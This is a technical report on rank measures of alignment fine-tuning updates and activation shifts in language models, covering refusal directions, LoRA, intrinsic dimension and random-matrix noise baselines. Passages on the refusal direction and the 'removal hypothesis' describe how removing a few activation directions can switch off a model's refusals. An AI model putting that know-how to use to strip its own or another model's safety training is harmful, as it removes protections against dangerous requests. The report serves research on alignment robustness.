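# Measuring the effective dimensionality of alignment fine-tuning updates

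## What is a fine-tuning update, and what does its dimensionality mean?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weight matrices, large tables of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, has 168 of these matrices in its main layers, the largest with 4,864 rows and 896 columns. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then train it further on smaller, more selective data (fine-tuning). Alignment fine-tuning aims to make a model follow instructions, answer in ways people prefer and refuse dangerous requests.

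Alignment fine-tuning changes hundreds of millions of numbers even in a small model, so researchers try to summarise the change. A popular summary is its rank, roughly the number of independent directions the change uses. People have drawn strong conclusions from rank about how easily someone could remove a model's alignment or protect it. Whether those conclusions hold depends a good deal on exactly what changed and which kind of rank they measured.

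### Weights, activations and alignment training

A model processes a prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by weight matrices and adds the results back to the lists. The lists at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 entries. Unlike the weights, the activations change from prompt to prompt.

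After pretraining, a model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Supervised fine-tuning corrects much of this behavior. A developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token.

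Preference training starts from comparisons instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. The developer fits a second network, the reward model, to many of these choices, then trains the language model to score well on it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT this way, and human raters preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training objective also penalizes the model, with strength β, for moving away from the model that supervised fine-tuning produced.

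Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

averaged over the comparisons. Here π(y) is the probability the model gives to an answer, π_ref is the same probability under the starting model, y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, relative to where they started. In both methods β restrains how far the model's *outputs* move. Nothing in either objective restrains the rank of the change in the weights.

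To train a model to refuse, developers use the same algorithms and include harmful requests in the data for either kind of training, with refusals as the good answers.

### The two objects that people measure

The **weight update**, ΔW, is a weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the same matrix before fine-tuning. Every weight matrix in the model has its own ΔW, and computing it requires only the two checkpoints.

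The **activation shift matrix**, M, describes what the update does to the model's internal state. Run the same n prompts through the base model and the aligned model, record the activations h at one layer, and subtract:

$$M = \big[\,h_{\text{aligned}}(x_1) - h_{\text{base}}(x_1),\ \dots,\ h_{\text{aligned}}(x_n) - h_{\text{base}}(x_n)\,\big]$$

Each column of M corresponds to one prompt. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, used 200 harmful requests and took the activations at the last token of each. M therefore has 200 columns, so its rank cannot exceed 200, however many entries the activations have.

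A low rank in one of these objects does not imply a low rank in the other. M at a given layer reflects the combined effects of every changed matrix before it, after nonlinear steps, and only for the chosen prompts. Nakamura points out that a distributed computation that writes its result into a few directions will look low-rank in M.

The **refusal direction** is closely related to M but doesn't involve the base model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a chat model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the average over 128 harmless ones. They repeated this at each layer and each token position after the instruction, then kept the direction that best switched refusal off when removed and on when added, without otherwise changing the model much.

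The difference between two averages is always a single vector, so the recipe would return one direction even if refusal depended on fifty. Only the tests that remove or add that direction give evidence about whether one is enough. The phrase "the refusal direction" is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found that the directions differ. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the directions for refusals over a missing capability or a vague request.

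### Splitting a matrix into directions

Every rank measure of these matrices starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value. The matrix maps an input along a piece's input direction to that piece's output direction and multiplies its length by the singular value. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

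Take a made-up update small enough to work out by hand:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Feed it the input (1, 1, 0) and out comes (3, 3, 0), the same direction at three times the length. The input (1, −1, 0) comes out unchanged. The input (0, 0, 1) shrinks to a tenth. These inputs are at right angles, so they are the singular directions, and the singular values are 3, 1 and 0.1:

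$$\Delta W = 3\begin{pmatrix} .5 & .5 & 0 \\ .5 & .5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix} .5 & -.5 & 0 \\ -.5 & .5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

(The inputs keep their direction here because the matrix is symmetric. In a real update the input and output directions differ.)

The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, here 9 + 1 + 0.01 = 10.01. Squaring the matrix's nine entries and adding them gives the same total. The strongest direction holds 89.9% of the energy, the next 10.0%, and the last 0.1%.

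The output directions of M are directions in activation space, and the input side shows how strongly each prompt's activations moved along them.

### Five things called "dimension"

**Algebraic rank**, the textbook definition of rank, is the number of singular values that are not exactly zero. The matrix above has rank 3. Replacing the 0.1 with zero lowers the rank to 2, although 99.9% of the energy remains. Ordinary training hardly ever leaves a singular value at exactly zero, so full fine-tuning gives updates of full algebraic rank, which makes the measure uninformative for most purposes.

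**Spectral rank measures** count directions in ways that take the sizes of the singular values into account. The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, which gives 1.1 for the little matrix. The energy rank is the smallest number of directions that hold a stated share of the energy, and at 95% it is 2. The entropy rank is computed from how evenly the singular values are spread, and it is about 1.9. All three differ from the algebraic rank, which is 3.

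Papers use the name "effective rank" for several of these measures. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, follows earlier work in using it for the entropy rank, but also applies it to a family of measures that includes the stable rank. Nakamura uses it for the 95% energy rank. These measures can differ greatly on real updates. For one supervised fine-tune of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf found an entropy rank at 82% of the maximum and a stable rank at 10%. From here on, this report uses the names stable rank, entropy rank and energy rank, whatever the original paper called them.

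**Signal rank** is the number of directions in an update that are stronger than noise alone would produce. Altaf measured it by comparing released instruct models with their base models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an average of only 22 directions per matrix were stronger than the strongest direction of a random matrix of the same shape and energy, though most of the matrices have room for 896. A much looser threshold, a hundredth of the largest singular value, included 99% of the update's singular values. Across the thirteen pairs of released models, the average signal rank per matrix ranged from 22 to 243.

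**Functional rank** is the smallest number of directions one must keep to retain a behaviour, or remove to lose it. It need not match the energy rank. Nakamura found that the 95% energy rank of M, averaged over layers, was about 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 17 for Gemma-2-9B. Nakamura then removed the strongest directions from the aligned models' activations and counted refusals of harmful prompts. Gemma had the highest energy rank but the lowest functional rank, since it stopped refusing after losing a single direction. Qwen stopped after losing ten or more, and Llama stopped only after losing twenty over a wider band of layers.

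**Intrinsic dimension** is the odd one out, because it does not come from the singular values of anything. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many numbers training really needs to adjust. Their procedure freezes all D starting weights, draws a random D-by-d matrix P, and trains only d new numbers:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\,\theta_d$$

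The experimenter restricts training to a random d-dimensional slice of the network's weight space and raises d until training succeeds. By convention, success means reaching 90% of the performance of ordinary training.

Li and colleagues illustrate intrinsic dimension with 1,000 parameters in ten groups of a hundred, where the only task is to make each group add up to a given total. These ten constraints leave 990 directions in which the parameters can move without spoiling a solution, so the intrinsic dimension is 10. For a digit-recognising network with 199,210 weights, they measured an intrinsic dimension of about 750.

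Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, needed 207 numbers to reach the 90% mark on a paraphrase-detection task. The figure fell as pretraining went on, and larger models tended to need fewer numbers.

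A dimensionality of 207 has little to do with the rank of the update. Suppose d is 1, so that training adjusts a single number and moves all the weights along one random line. Each weight matrix then changes by a multiple of a random matrix. Since a random matrix has full rank, so does the update to every weight matrix in the network. Conversely, a rank-one update to a single 896-by-896 matrix takes 1,791 independent numbers to specify.

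The measured value also depends on the performance required and on how the estimate is made. When Li and colleagues required full performance instead of 90%, the value varied widely and could be nearly as high as D. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that the gradient-based estimate also changes with the tolerance and the optimiser. In its experiments, networks with most of their weights pruned and the rest fine-tuned often reached a low loss with fewer parameters than the random slices needed, so the estimate is not the minimum number of parameters for the task.

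### LoRA, where the rank is a setting

A great deal of fine-tuning does not adjust the full matrices at all. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the pretrained matrix W, with d rows and k columns, and training two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

The update is ΔW = BA, where B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and r is small. A maps any input to r numbers, and B uses them as weights in a sum of its r columns. So the rank of ΔW is at most r, and the person who set up the run chose r.

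Finding a low rank in a LoRA update proves nothing about alignment, because an update trained with r = 8 has rank 8 or less whether the training data is safety examples, cooking recipes or random characters.

LoRA shows that a low-rank update can be enough. Hu and colleagues had guessed this from work on intrinsic dimension, and they found that a rank of one or two sufficed on GPT-3, in matrices whose full rank is 12,288. This does not show which update unconstrained training would produce. Altaf cites earlier measurements in which full fine-tuning updates needed 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank to retain 90% of their energy.

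The size of the smallest sufficient update depends on the training signal as well as the task. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank LoRA until Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had only 13 trainable parameters. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters raised it to 83%. They argue that a model trained on demonstrations has to absorb every detail of the example text, relevant or not, whereas a reward carries very little information and nearly all of it is useful.

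### Why anyone wants the number

Much of the interest comes from the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *LIMA* that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples. In a comparison over 300 prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. Only 13 of the training examples contained a full or partial refusal, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

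"Knowledge" and "format" are vague terms, and critics have pointed to tasks where performance keeps improving with more post-training. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced these terms with a quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task when given access to the model's weights. The hypothesis then becomes that this program is short for many hard tasks. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusal, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong performance on some of these tasks.

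Even if alignment adds so little, its update need not have low rank, because a short program can produce a full-rank one. A random seed and 207 numbers fit in under a kilobyte, and they can change every matrix in the network at full rank, as the single-dial example showed. It is still reasonable to expect alignment to have a small effect on the weights, and Altaf describes recent work that looked for this effect in the rank of ΔW and of the weights themselves.

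People who do find a small footprint tend to draw one of two conclusions from it.

The removal hypothesis is that low-rank alignment is fragile. Nakamura gives a precise version for activations. If k directions hold 95% of the energy of M, an attacker who has the base model and can edit the aligned model's activations can undo 95% of the shift by replacing their components along those k directions with the base model's. The edit is smaller when k is smaller. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises a related worry, that jailbreaking prompts easily defeat alignment despite the resources spent on it, and tries to measure how much of what alignment teaches is superficial.

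The preservation hypothesis is a much more optimistic interpretation of the same low dimensionality. Companies routinely fine-tune aligned models again for their own purposes, and the new training can damage the alignment. If alignment occupies only a few directions, a developer could find them, keep later training from changing the model along them, and leave the thousands of other directions free for the new task.

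## Why do rank measures disagree about the same update?

Altaf found very different values for the entropy rank and stable rank of one fine-tune, and neither is a mistake. Both measures summarize the same singular values as one number, but they give different weight to the strongest directions. If an update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, that weighting largely determines whether it looks low-rank.

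### The five formulas

Write the singular values in order as σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r, where r is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. Each direction's share of the energy is

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The **threshold count** is the number of singular values that reach some fraction of the largest, for example 1%:

$$\#\{\,i : \sigma_i \ge 0.01\,\sigma_1\}$$

Numerical software computes rank the same way but with a far lower threshold. Under Matlab's default rule, as given in Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, the threshold for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix in double precision is roughly a ten-trillionth of the largest singular value.

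The **energy rank**, set here at 90%, counts directions from the strongest down:

$$\min\{\,k : p_1 + \dots + p_k \ge 0.9\}$$

The **entropy rank** comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank that an optimiser could lower in small steps, which is impossible with a whole number. They divided each singular value by the sum of them all and took the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

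$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal, and taking its exponential turns it back into a count. q uses the singular values, while p uses their squares.

The **participation ratio** squares the energy shares, adds them up and inverts the total. The **stable rank** inverts the largest share and ignores how the rest of the energy is divided:

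$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad \text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} = \frac{1}{p_1}$$

If K directions are equally strong and the rest are zero, four of the five measures equal K, and the 90% energy rank is about 0.9K. Multiplying every entry of an update by the same nonzero number leaves all five measures unchanged, so none of them shows how large the update is.

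Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. *Sampling from large matrices*, by Rudelson and Vershynin, calls the stable rank the "numerical rank", a term that elsewhere means the number of singular values above a threshold. Ipsen and Saibaba list "effective rank" as another name for the stable rank. They also use "intrinsic dimension" for the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues divided by the largest, which is unrelated to the intrinsic dimension that Li and colleagues measured by training in random subspaces.

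### One update with five different ranks

Suppose an update has 1,000 directions. Ten of them hold 5% of the energy each, and the other 990 share the remaining half equally, about 0.05% each. A strong direction has 99 times the energy of a weak one, so its singular value is √99 ≈ 9.95 times as large.

The threshold count is 1,000 at a 1% threshold, because even the weak singular values are 10.05% of the largest. The count is still 1,000 at a 10% threshold but drops to 10 at 11%. No threshold gives a count between 10 and 1,000.

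The **entropy rank** is about 883. The ten strong directions hold half of the energy but only 9% of the sum of the singular values, so the distribution of singular values looks almost even. Using the energy shares p in the same formula would give 199. Some papers use p, including *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which uses an entropy of this kind to decide how many directions to keep when restoring a model's safety training. Two papers can therefore both report an "entropy" measure of the same matrix and differ by more than a factor of four.

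The unsquared version suits covariance matrices, which Roy and Vetterli had in mind, because the singular values of a covariance matrix are variances and so already measure energy. Roy and Vetterli also give the entropy rank a concrete meaning in that setting. The product of many independent random vectors has an enormous number of coefficients, but only some of them matter for reconstructing it. The entropy rank is the average number that matter per vector. In a weight update, energy is the square of the singular value, so leaving out the square gives the small singular values too much weight.

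The **90% energy rank** is 802, because the ten strong directions supply 50% of the energy and another 792 weak ones supply the next 40%. The rank would be 10 at a 50% threshold and 901 at a 95% threshold.

**Participation ratio: about 40.** The sum of squared shares is

$$10 \times 0.05^2 + 990 \times 0.000505^2 \approx 0.02500 + 0.00025$$

and one divided by this is 39.6. The 990 weak directions contribute only 1% of the sum. Ten directions with *all* the energy would give a participation ratio of 10. These ten have half, and halving a share quarters its square, so the result is four times as large.

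The **stable rank** is 20, which is the total energy (1) divided by the top direction's share (0.05). The 990 weak directions affect it only through their combined energy, so it would still be 20 if 50 or 50,000 directions shared that half of the energy, as long as each stayed weaker than the top one.

Most people looking at a chart of these singular values would say the update has ten important directions, but none of the five measures gives ten at the settings above. *Effective Dimensionality* (Del Giudice, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, warns against reading such numbers as descriptions of geometric shape. One of its examples is an ellipsoid with one long axis and two shorter ones. The ellipsoid has an effective dimension of exactly 2 but looks nothing like a flat disc.

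### The Rényi family

Three of the five measures are closely related. Altaf writes them as members of one family, the exponentials of the Rényi entropies of p:

$$R_\alpha = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The number α is called the order. Order 0 is the number of nonzero directions, and the threshold count is the same count with a cutoff. Order 1 is defined as a limit, which equals the exponential of the Shannon entropy of p (199 in the example). Order 2 is the participation ratio, and the limit as α goes to infinity is the stable rank.

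Roy and Vetterli's entropy rank is outside this family because it is computed from q. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) describes two parallel families, one built on the singular values and one on their squares. The entropy rank is the order-1 member of the first family, and the energy rank belongs to neither.

To see how the order works, pick a random bit of the update's energy and note the share held by the direction it lies in. R is one divided by a kind of average of that share:

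$$R_\alpha = 1 \Big/ \Big(\sum_i p_i \cdot p_i^{\alpha-1}\Big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

In the example, half of the energy lies in directions that each hold 1/20 of the total, and half in directions that each hold 1/1980. The average share is the arithmetic mean, 1/39.6, at order 2, the geometric mean, 1/199, at order 1, and the harmonic mean, 1/1000, at order 0. At infinite order it is the largest share, 1/20. Raising the order pulls the average towards the larger shares, so the average never falls and the rank, which is its reciprocal, never increases.

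This holds for any list of shares. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove it in a more general form. They write the Rényi entropy of n shares as ln n minus a divergence, which measures how far the shares are from being equal, and prove that this divergence never decreases as the order rises. Taking exponentials gives

$$R_\alpha = n\,e^{-D_\alpha}$$

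so a larger divergence means a smaller rank.

Measures of neighbouring orders can differ widely. In the example, the participation ratio is 40 and the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the same shares is 199. An appendix to *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) proves that the first never exceeds the second, and concludes that the two "provide similar characterizations of effective dimensionality". That holds for many spectra, but I don't think it holds for the example.

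The stable rank is below the participation ratio for every matrix whose nonzero singular values aren't all equal, so finding this gap in an update reveals nothing specific about it. Even a random 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has an algebraic rank of 1,000, a participation ratio of about 500 and a stable rank of about 250. Altaf argues that the useful information is how far each measure falls below its own value on noise. A stable rank of 20 is far below 250, while a threshold count of 1,000 is equal to or slightly above what a random matrix would give.

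The energy rank can be smaller or larger than the other two measures. If all 1,000 directions had equal energy, the 90% energy rank would be 900 and the participation ratio would be 1,000. In the worked example, the energy rank is twenty times the larger of the other two measures.

### Changing the example

One variation enlarges the matrix and adds 1,000 directions, each with a singular value 2% as large as the strongest. Together they add only 2% to the energy. A separate variation adds to the original update a single direction three times as strong as any of the ten.

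| Measure | Original | With 1,000 tiny directions | With one outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (1%) | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,001 |
| Entropy rank | 883 | 1,385 | 834 |
| 90% energy rank | 802 | 838 | 714 |
| Participation ratio | 39.6 | 41.2 | 9.2 |
| Stable rank | 20 | 20.4 | 3.2 |

The tiny directions double the threshold count and raise the entropy rank by more than half, but hardly change the other measures. If the new directions are even weaker, at 0.5% of the largest, the threshold count returns to 1,000 because they no longer reach the cutoff. The entropy rank is still about 1,063, even though the new directions add only 0.125% to the energy.

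Tails like this are a practical problem because developers usually release model weights in bf16, which keeps only eight significant bits of each number. Altaf notes that this rounding adds a small noise matrix to the measured update, with many tiny singular values that the stable rank largely ignores. When an update is very small, much of its threshold count may come from rounding error.

The outlier has the opposite effect, lowering the stable rank from 20 to 3.2 and the participation ratio from 39.6 to 9.2, although all the original directions keep their original strength. The threshold count stays high at 1,001, but it also depends on σ₁. If the outlier were eleven times as strong as the ten strong directions, instead of three, the 990 weak directions would fall below 1% of σ₁ and the count would drop to 11.

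Ipsen and Saibaba give a cleaner case. Take 1,000 equal directions plus one that is α times as strong. The stable rank is

$$1 + \frac{1000}{\alpha^2}$$

which is 11 when α is 10. Delete the column with the strong direction and the stable rank jumps to 1,000. Deleting a column can never raise the algebraic rank.

The stable rank of a sum can also exceed the sum of the stable ranks, which can't happen with algebraic rank. Suppose a later stage of training reduces that outlier from ten times the others' strength to the same strength as the others. The later update changes only one direction, so its stable rank is 1. The first update has a stable rank of 11, but the sum of the two has a stable rank of 1,001. Anyone comparing stages of alignment training should therefore measure the combined update directly instead of inferring its stable rank from those of the stages.

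A quick way to check for outliers is to remove the strongest direction and recompute the stable rank. Altaf did this for every update and found that no single direction accounted for the gap in stable rank between the update and noise.

### Why the rank of W hardly registers a small update

Some studies measure the rank of the whole weight matrix W before and after fine-tuning, and compare the two numbers. If the update is small, this comparison is nearly blind to it. Weyl's inequality limits how far each singular value can move:

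$$|\sigma_i(W + \Delta W) - \sigma_i(W)| \le \sigma_1(\Delta W)$$

In words, no singular value of W can change by more than the largest singular value of the update.

Suppose a weight matrix W has 1,000 singular values running from 10 down to 1, and the largest singular value of the update ΔW is 0.05. Adding ΔW can change each singular value of W by at most 0.05, so the largest must end up between 9.95 and 10.05, and the smallest between 0.95 and 1.05. These limits are the same whether ΔW has rank 1 or has rank 1,000 with every singular value equal to 0.05, so every measure of W's rank would barely change in either case.

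Real updates are small, which makes this worse. An update whose overall size is 8% of W's has 0.64% as much energy as W, because energy scales with the square of size. Any measure based on energy shares will therefore mostly reflect the pretrained weights.

Weyl's inequality still allows a singular value of W that starts at 0.02 to fall to zero or rise to 0.07, so a measure that counts weak directions might still change. Altaf therefore tested this by adding random updates of realistic size to W, to check a claim that post-training is superficial because the entropy rank of W hardly changes.

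The inequality also implies that rounding error cannot create a direction in the measured update that is stronger than the error's own largest singular value. Altaf simulates the error for each released model and uses that value as a floor, so rounding alone cannot explain a direction above it.

### Choosing a measure

The energy rank is the right measure for storing or reconstructing an update. Keeping the k strongest directions gives the closest possible rank-k copy, and the energy lost is the energy of the directions left out. In the example, keeping 20 directions based on the stable rank would retain only 50.5% of the energy. Nakamura's version of the removal hypothesis relies on the same arithmetic.

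The participation ratio is a reasonable measure of how concentrated an update is overall. The stable rank describes how dominant the top direction is, which matters when the concern is the largest effect on any single input. For example, Rudelson and Vershynin proved that a random sample of roughly r log r rows, where r is the stable rank, is enough to approximate a matrix with a small worst-case error.

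Del Giudice is much less keen on the infinite-order measure, calling it "too insensitive to be of use in most practical contexts". In the tutorial's three example sets of four variables, the largest eigenvalue is always half of the total, so the infinite-order measure is 2 whether two, three or four directions carry the variance. Del Giudice prefers order 1 for general use, with order 2 as a more conservative estimate. Altaf, who gets the largest gaps to noise from the stable rank, doesn't recommend it over the others either. For weight updates it seems sensible to report at least one measure that is sensitive to the tail of the spectrum and one that is sensitive to the top, since the measures disagree because of the spectrum's shape, and a single number can't show that shape.

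Rank measures on activations depend on the sample, because M covers only the prompts that someone chose to run, whereas ΔW is known in full. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) shows that the participation ratio is highly biased when samples are few, and offers a corrected estimator that it also applies to a language model's activations. Del Giudice explains that in a small sample the large eigenvalues tend to come out too large and the small ones too small, so the data looks lower-dimensional than it is. The same model may therefore have a lower participation ratio with 50 prompts than with 500.

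It's also risky to assume that the stable rank of a weight update describes the shift it causes in activations. The update acts on activations by multiplying them, and Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can take the stable rank from its maximum to its minimum without changing the algebraic rank. So a ΔW with nearly equal singular values can shift activations mostly along a few directions if the prompts' activations mostly point in a few directions.

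None of these measures separates signal from noise. A reader can't tell from 883, 802 or 40 whether the 990 weak directions in the example hold something the model learned or are random residue from training. The signal rank is meant to distinguish these two cases.

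## When does a real direction stand out from random noise?

Counting the real directions in an update requires knowing what its singular values would look like if it had none. Structureless noise favours no direction, but its singular values are still far from equal in matrices of the sizes that alignment researchers study, so one singular value can be much larger than others and still be noise.

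### Why pure noise has unequal eigenvalues

The theory works with eigenvalues instead of singular values, but they carry the same information. Put n samples of m numbers each into the columns of a matrix X, and form the sample covariance matrix

$$S = \frac{1}{n} X X^{\top}$$

Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of X, divided by n. Each eigenvalue is the average squared size of the samples along one direction, which is the variance if the data has mean zero. For M, the samples are prompts and the m numbers are activation entries. For ΔW, *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment* (Gupta, 2026) treats each row as a sample and each column as a dimension.

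Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, simulate 1,000 samples of 500 independent Gaussian numbers. The true variance is 1 in every direction, yet the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix S run from roughly 0.09 to 2.9. They remark that someone who saw only these eigenvalues could think the data had low-dimensional structure.

If a direction is chosen before the data are drawn, the measured variance along it will usually be within a few percent of 1. But the top eigenvector is chosen after the data are drawn, as the direction in the 500-dimensional space along which the samples happen to vary most. Its variance therefore looks large even when the data contain only noise. This effect shrinks with more samples and grows with more dimensions, so it depends on the aspect ratio γ = m/n, where m is the number of dimensions and n is the number of samples.

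The effect is larger still when there are fewer samples than dimensions. Suppose an activation shift matrix with 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions contains only noise, again with variance 1. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another (a typical cosine is 1/64), and each sample has a squared length of about 4,096. If the samples were exactly at right angles, S would have 200 eigenvalues near 4,096/200, or about 20.5, and 3,896 zeros. The small leftover cosines spread the 200 nonzero eigenvalues from about 12.4 to 30.5, so each is at least 12 times the true variance.

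### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Marchenko and Pastur worked out the whole distribution in 1967. Suppose the entries of X are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ², and let m and n both grow while γ stays fixed. The histogram of the eigenvalues then settles onto the curve

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\sigma^2\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma^2(1 \pm \sqrt{\gamma})^2$$

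between the two edges λ₋ and λ₊. This band is the bulk. If γ is above 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are exactly zero and the curve describes the others.

With σ = 1 and a hundred samples per dimension (γ = 0.01), the bulk runs from 0.81 to 1.21. With one sample per dimension, it runs from 0 to 4. Non-Gaussian entries, such as random values of plus or minus 1, give the same curve as long as they are independent and have equal variance. Real updates may not meet these conditions, so practical estimators have to account for that.

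The law describes proportions, so it alone allows a few eigenvalues to fall outside the band. *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) quotes a separate theorem that rules these out, because in pure noise the largest eigenvalue converges to the upper edge.

The upper edge also gives the noise baseline for the stable rank. In an m-by-n matrix of noise, the largest singular value is close to σ(√m + √n), and the total energy is close to mnσ². Dividing the energy by the square of the largest singular value gives

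$$\text{stable rank of noise} \approx \frac{mn}{(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n})^2}$$

For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the noise baseline is 4,096² / 128² = 1,024, a quarter of the maximum, as it is for every square matrix. For an 11,008-by-4,096 matrix, the shape of a feed-forward layer in a typical 7-billion-parameter model, the baseline is about 1,580. A measured stable rank of 1,000 would be close to the noise baseline in the square matrix but well below it in the rectangular one. When Altaf reports a stable rank at 10% of the maximum, the relevant comparison for a square matrix is 25%, not 100%.

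### Adding one real direction

The standard way to model a signal inside noise is the spiked covariance model, which the statistician Iain Johnstone proposed. Every sample is noise plus a random multiple of one fixed unit vector v, and the true covariance is

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2(I + \theta\, v v^{\top})$$

The true variance is σ²(1 + θ) along v and σ² in every direction perpendicular to v. These variances are the population eigenvalues, which we could recover exactly with unlimited data. The eigenvalues of S are the sample eigenvalues.

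The spike strength θ compares the signal with the noise in a single direction. The total noise is far larger because it fills every dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, a spike with θ = 10 contributes only about 0.24% of the expected energy.

Bandeira and colleagues add a spike to their simulation with 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples. At θ = 1.5, one eigenvalue sits clearly to the right of the bulk. At θ = 0.5, the histogram looks the same as it does for pure noise. The change happens at θ = √γ, which is 0.71 here, and it carries the name of Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), who analysed it in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Their theorem covers complex-valued Gaussian data. Baik and Silverstein prove the corresponding limits for real data too, Gaussian or not, and for any γ. The largest sample eigenvalue tends to

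$$\lambda_1 \to \begin{cases} \sigma^2(1+\theta)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma}{\theta}\right) & \text{if } \theta > \sqrt{\gamma} \\[2mm] \sigma^2(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2 & \text{if } \theta \le \sqrt{\gamma} \end{cases}$$

The formula is accurate at realistic sizes. Baik and Silverstein set two population eigenvalues to 3 and 4 in 1,000 dimensions and drew 2,000 Gaussian samples. The formula predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67, and their simulation gave 3.78 and 4.59. With 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 samples, the predictions were 6.00 and 6.67, and the simulated values were 5.85 and 6.40.

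### Where the threshold comes from

Bandeira and colleagues sketch a derivation that shows why weak spikes leave no trace. Set σ = 1 and let λ₁, …, λₘ be the eigenvalues of the noise alone. If adding the spike produces an eigenvalue λ outside the bulk, then for large m it must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda - \lambda_i} = \frac{1}{\theta}$$

The left side is largest at the upper edge of the bulk, where it equals 1/√γ, and it shrinks towards zero as λ increases. For a spike stronger than √γ, 1/θ is below this maximum, so the two sides are equal at some λ to the right of the edge, and the outlier appears there. If the spike is weaker than √γ, the equation has no solution outside the bulk because 1/θ is larger than the maximum, and the top eigenvalue stays at the edge.

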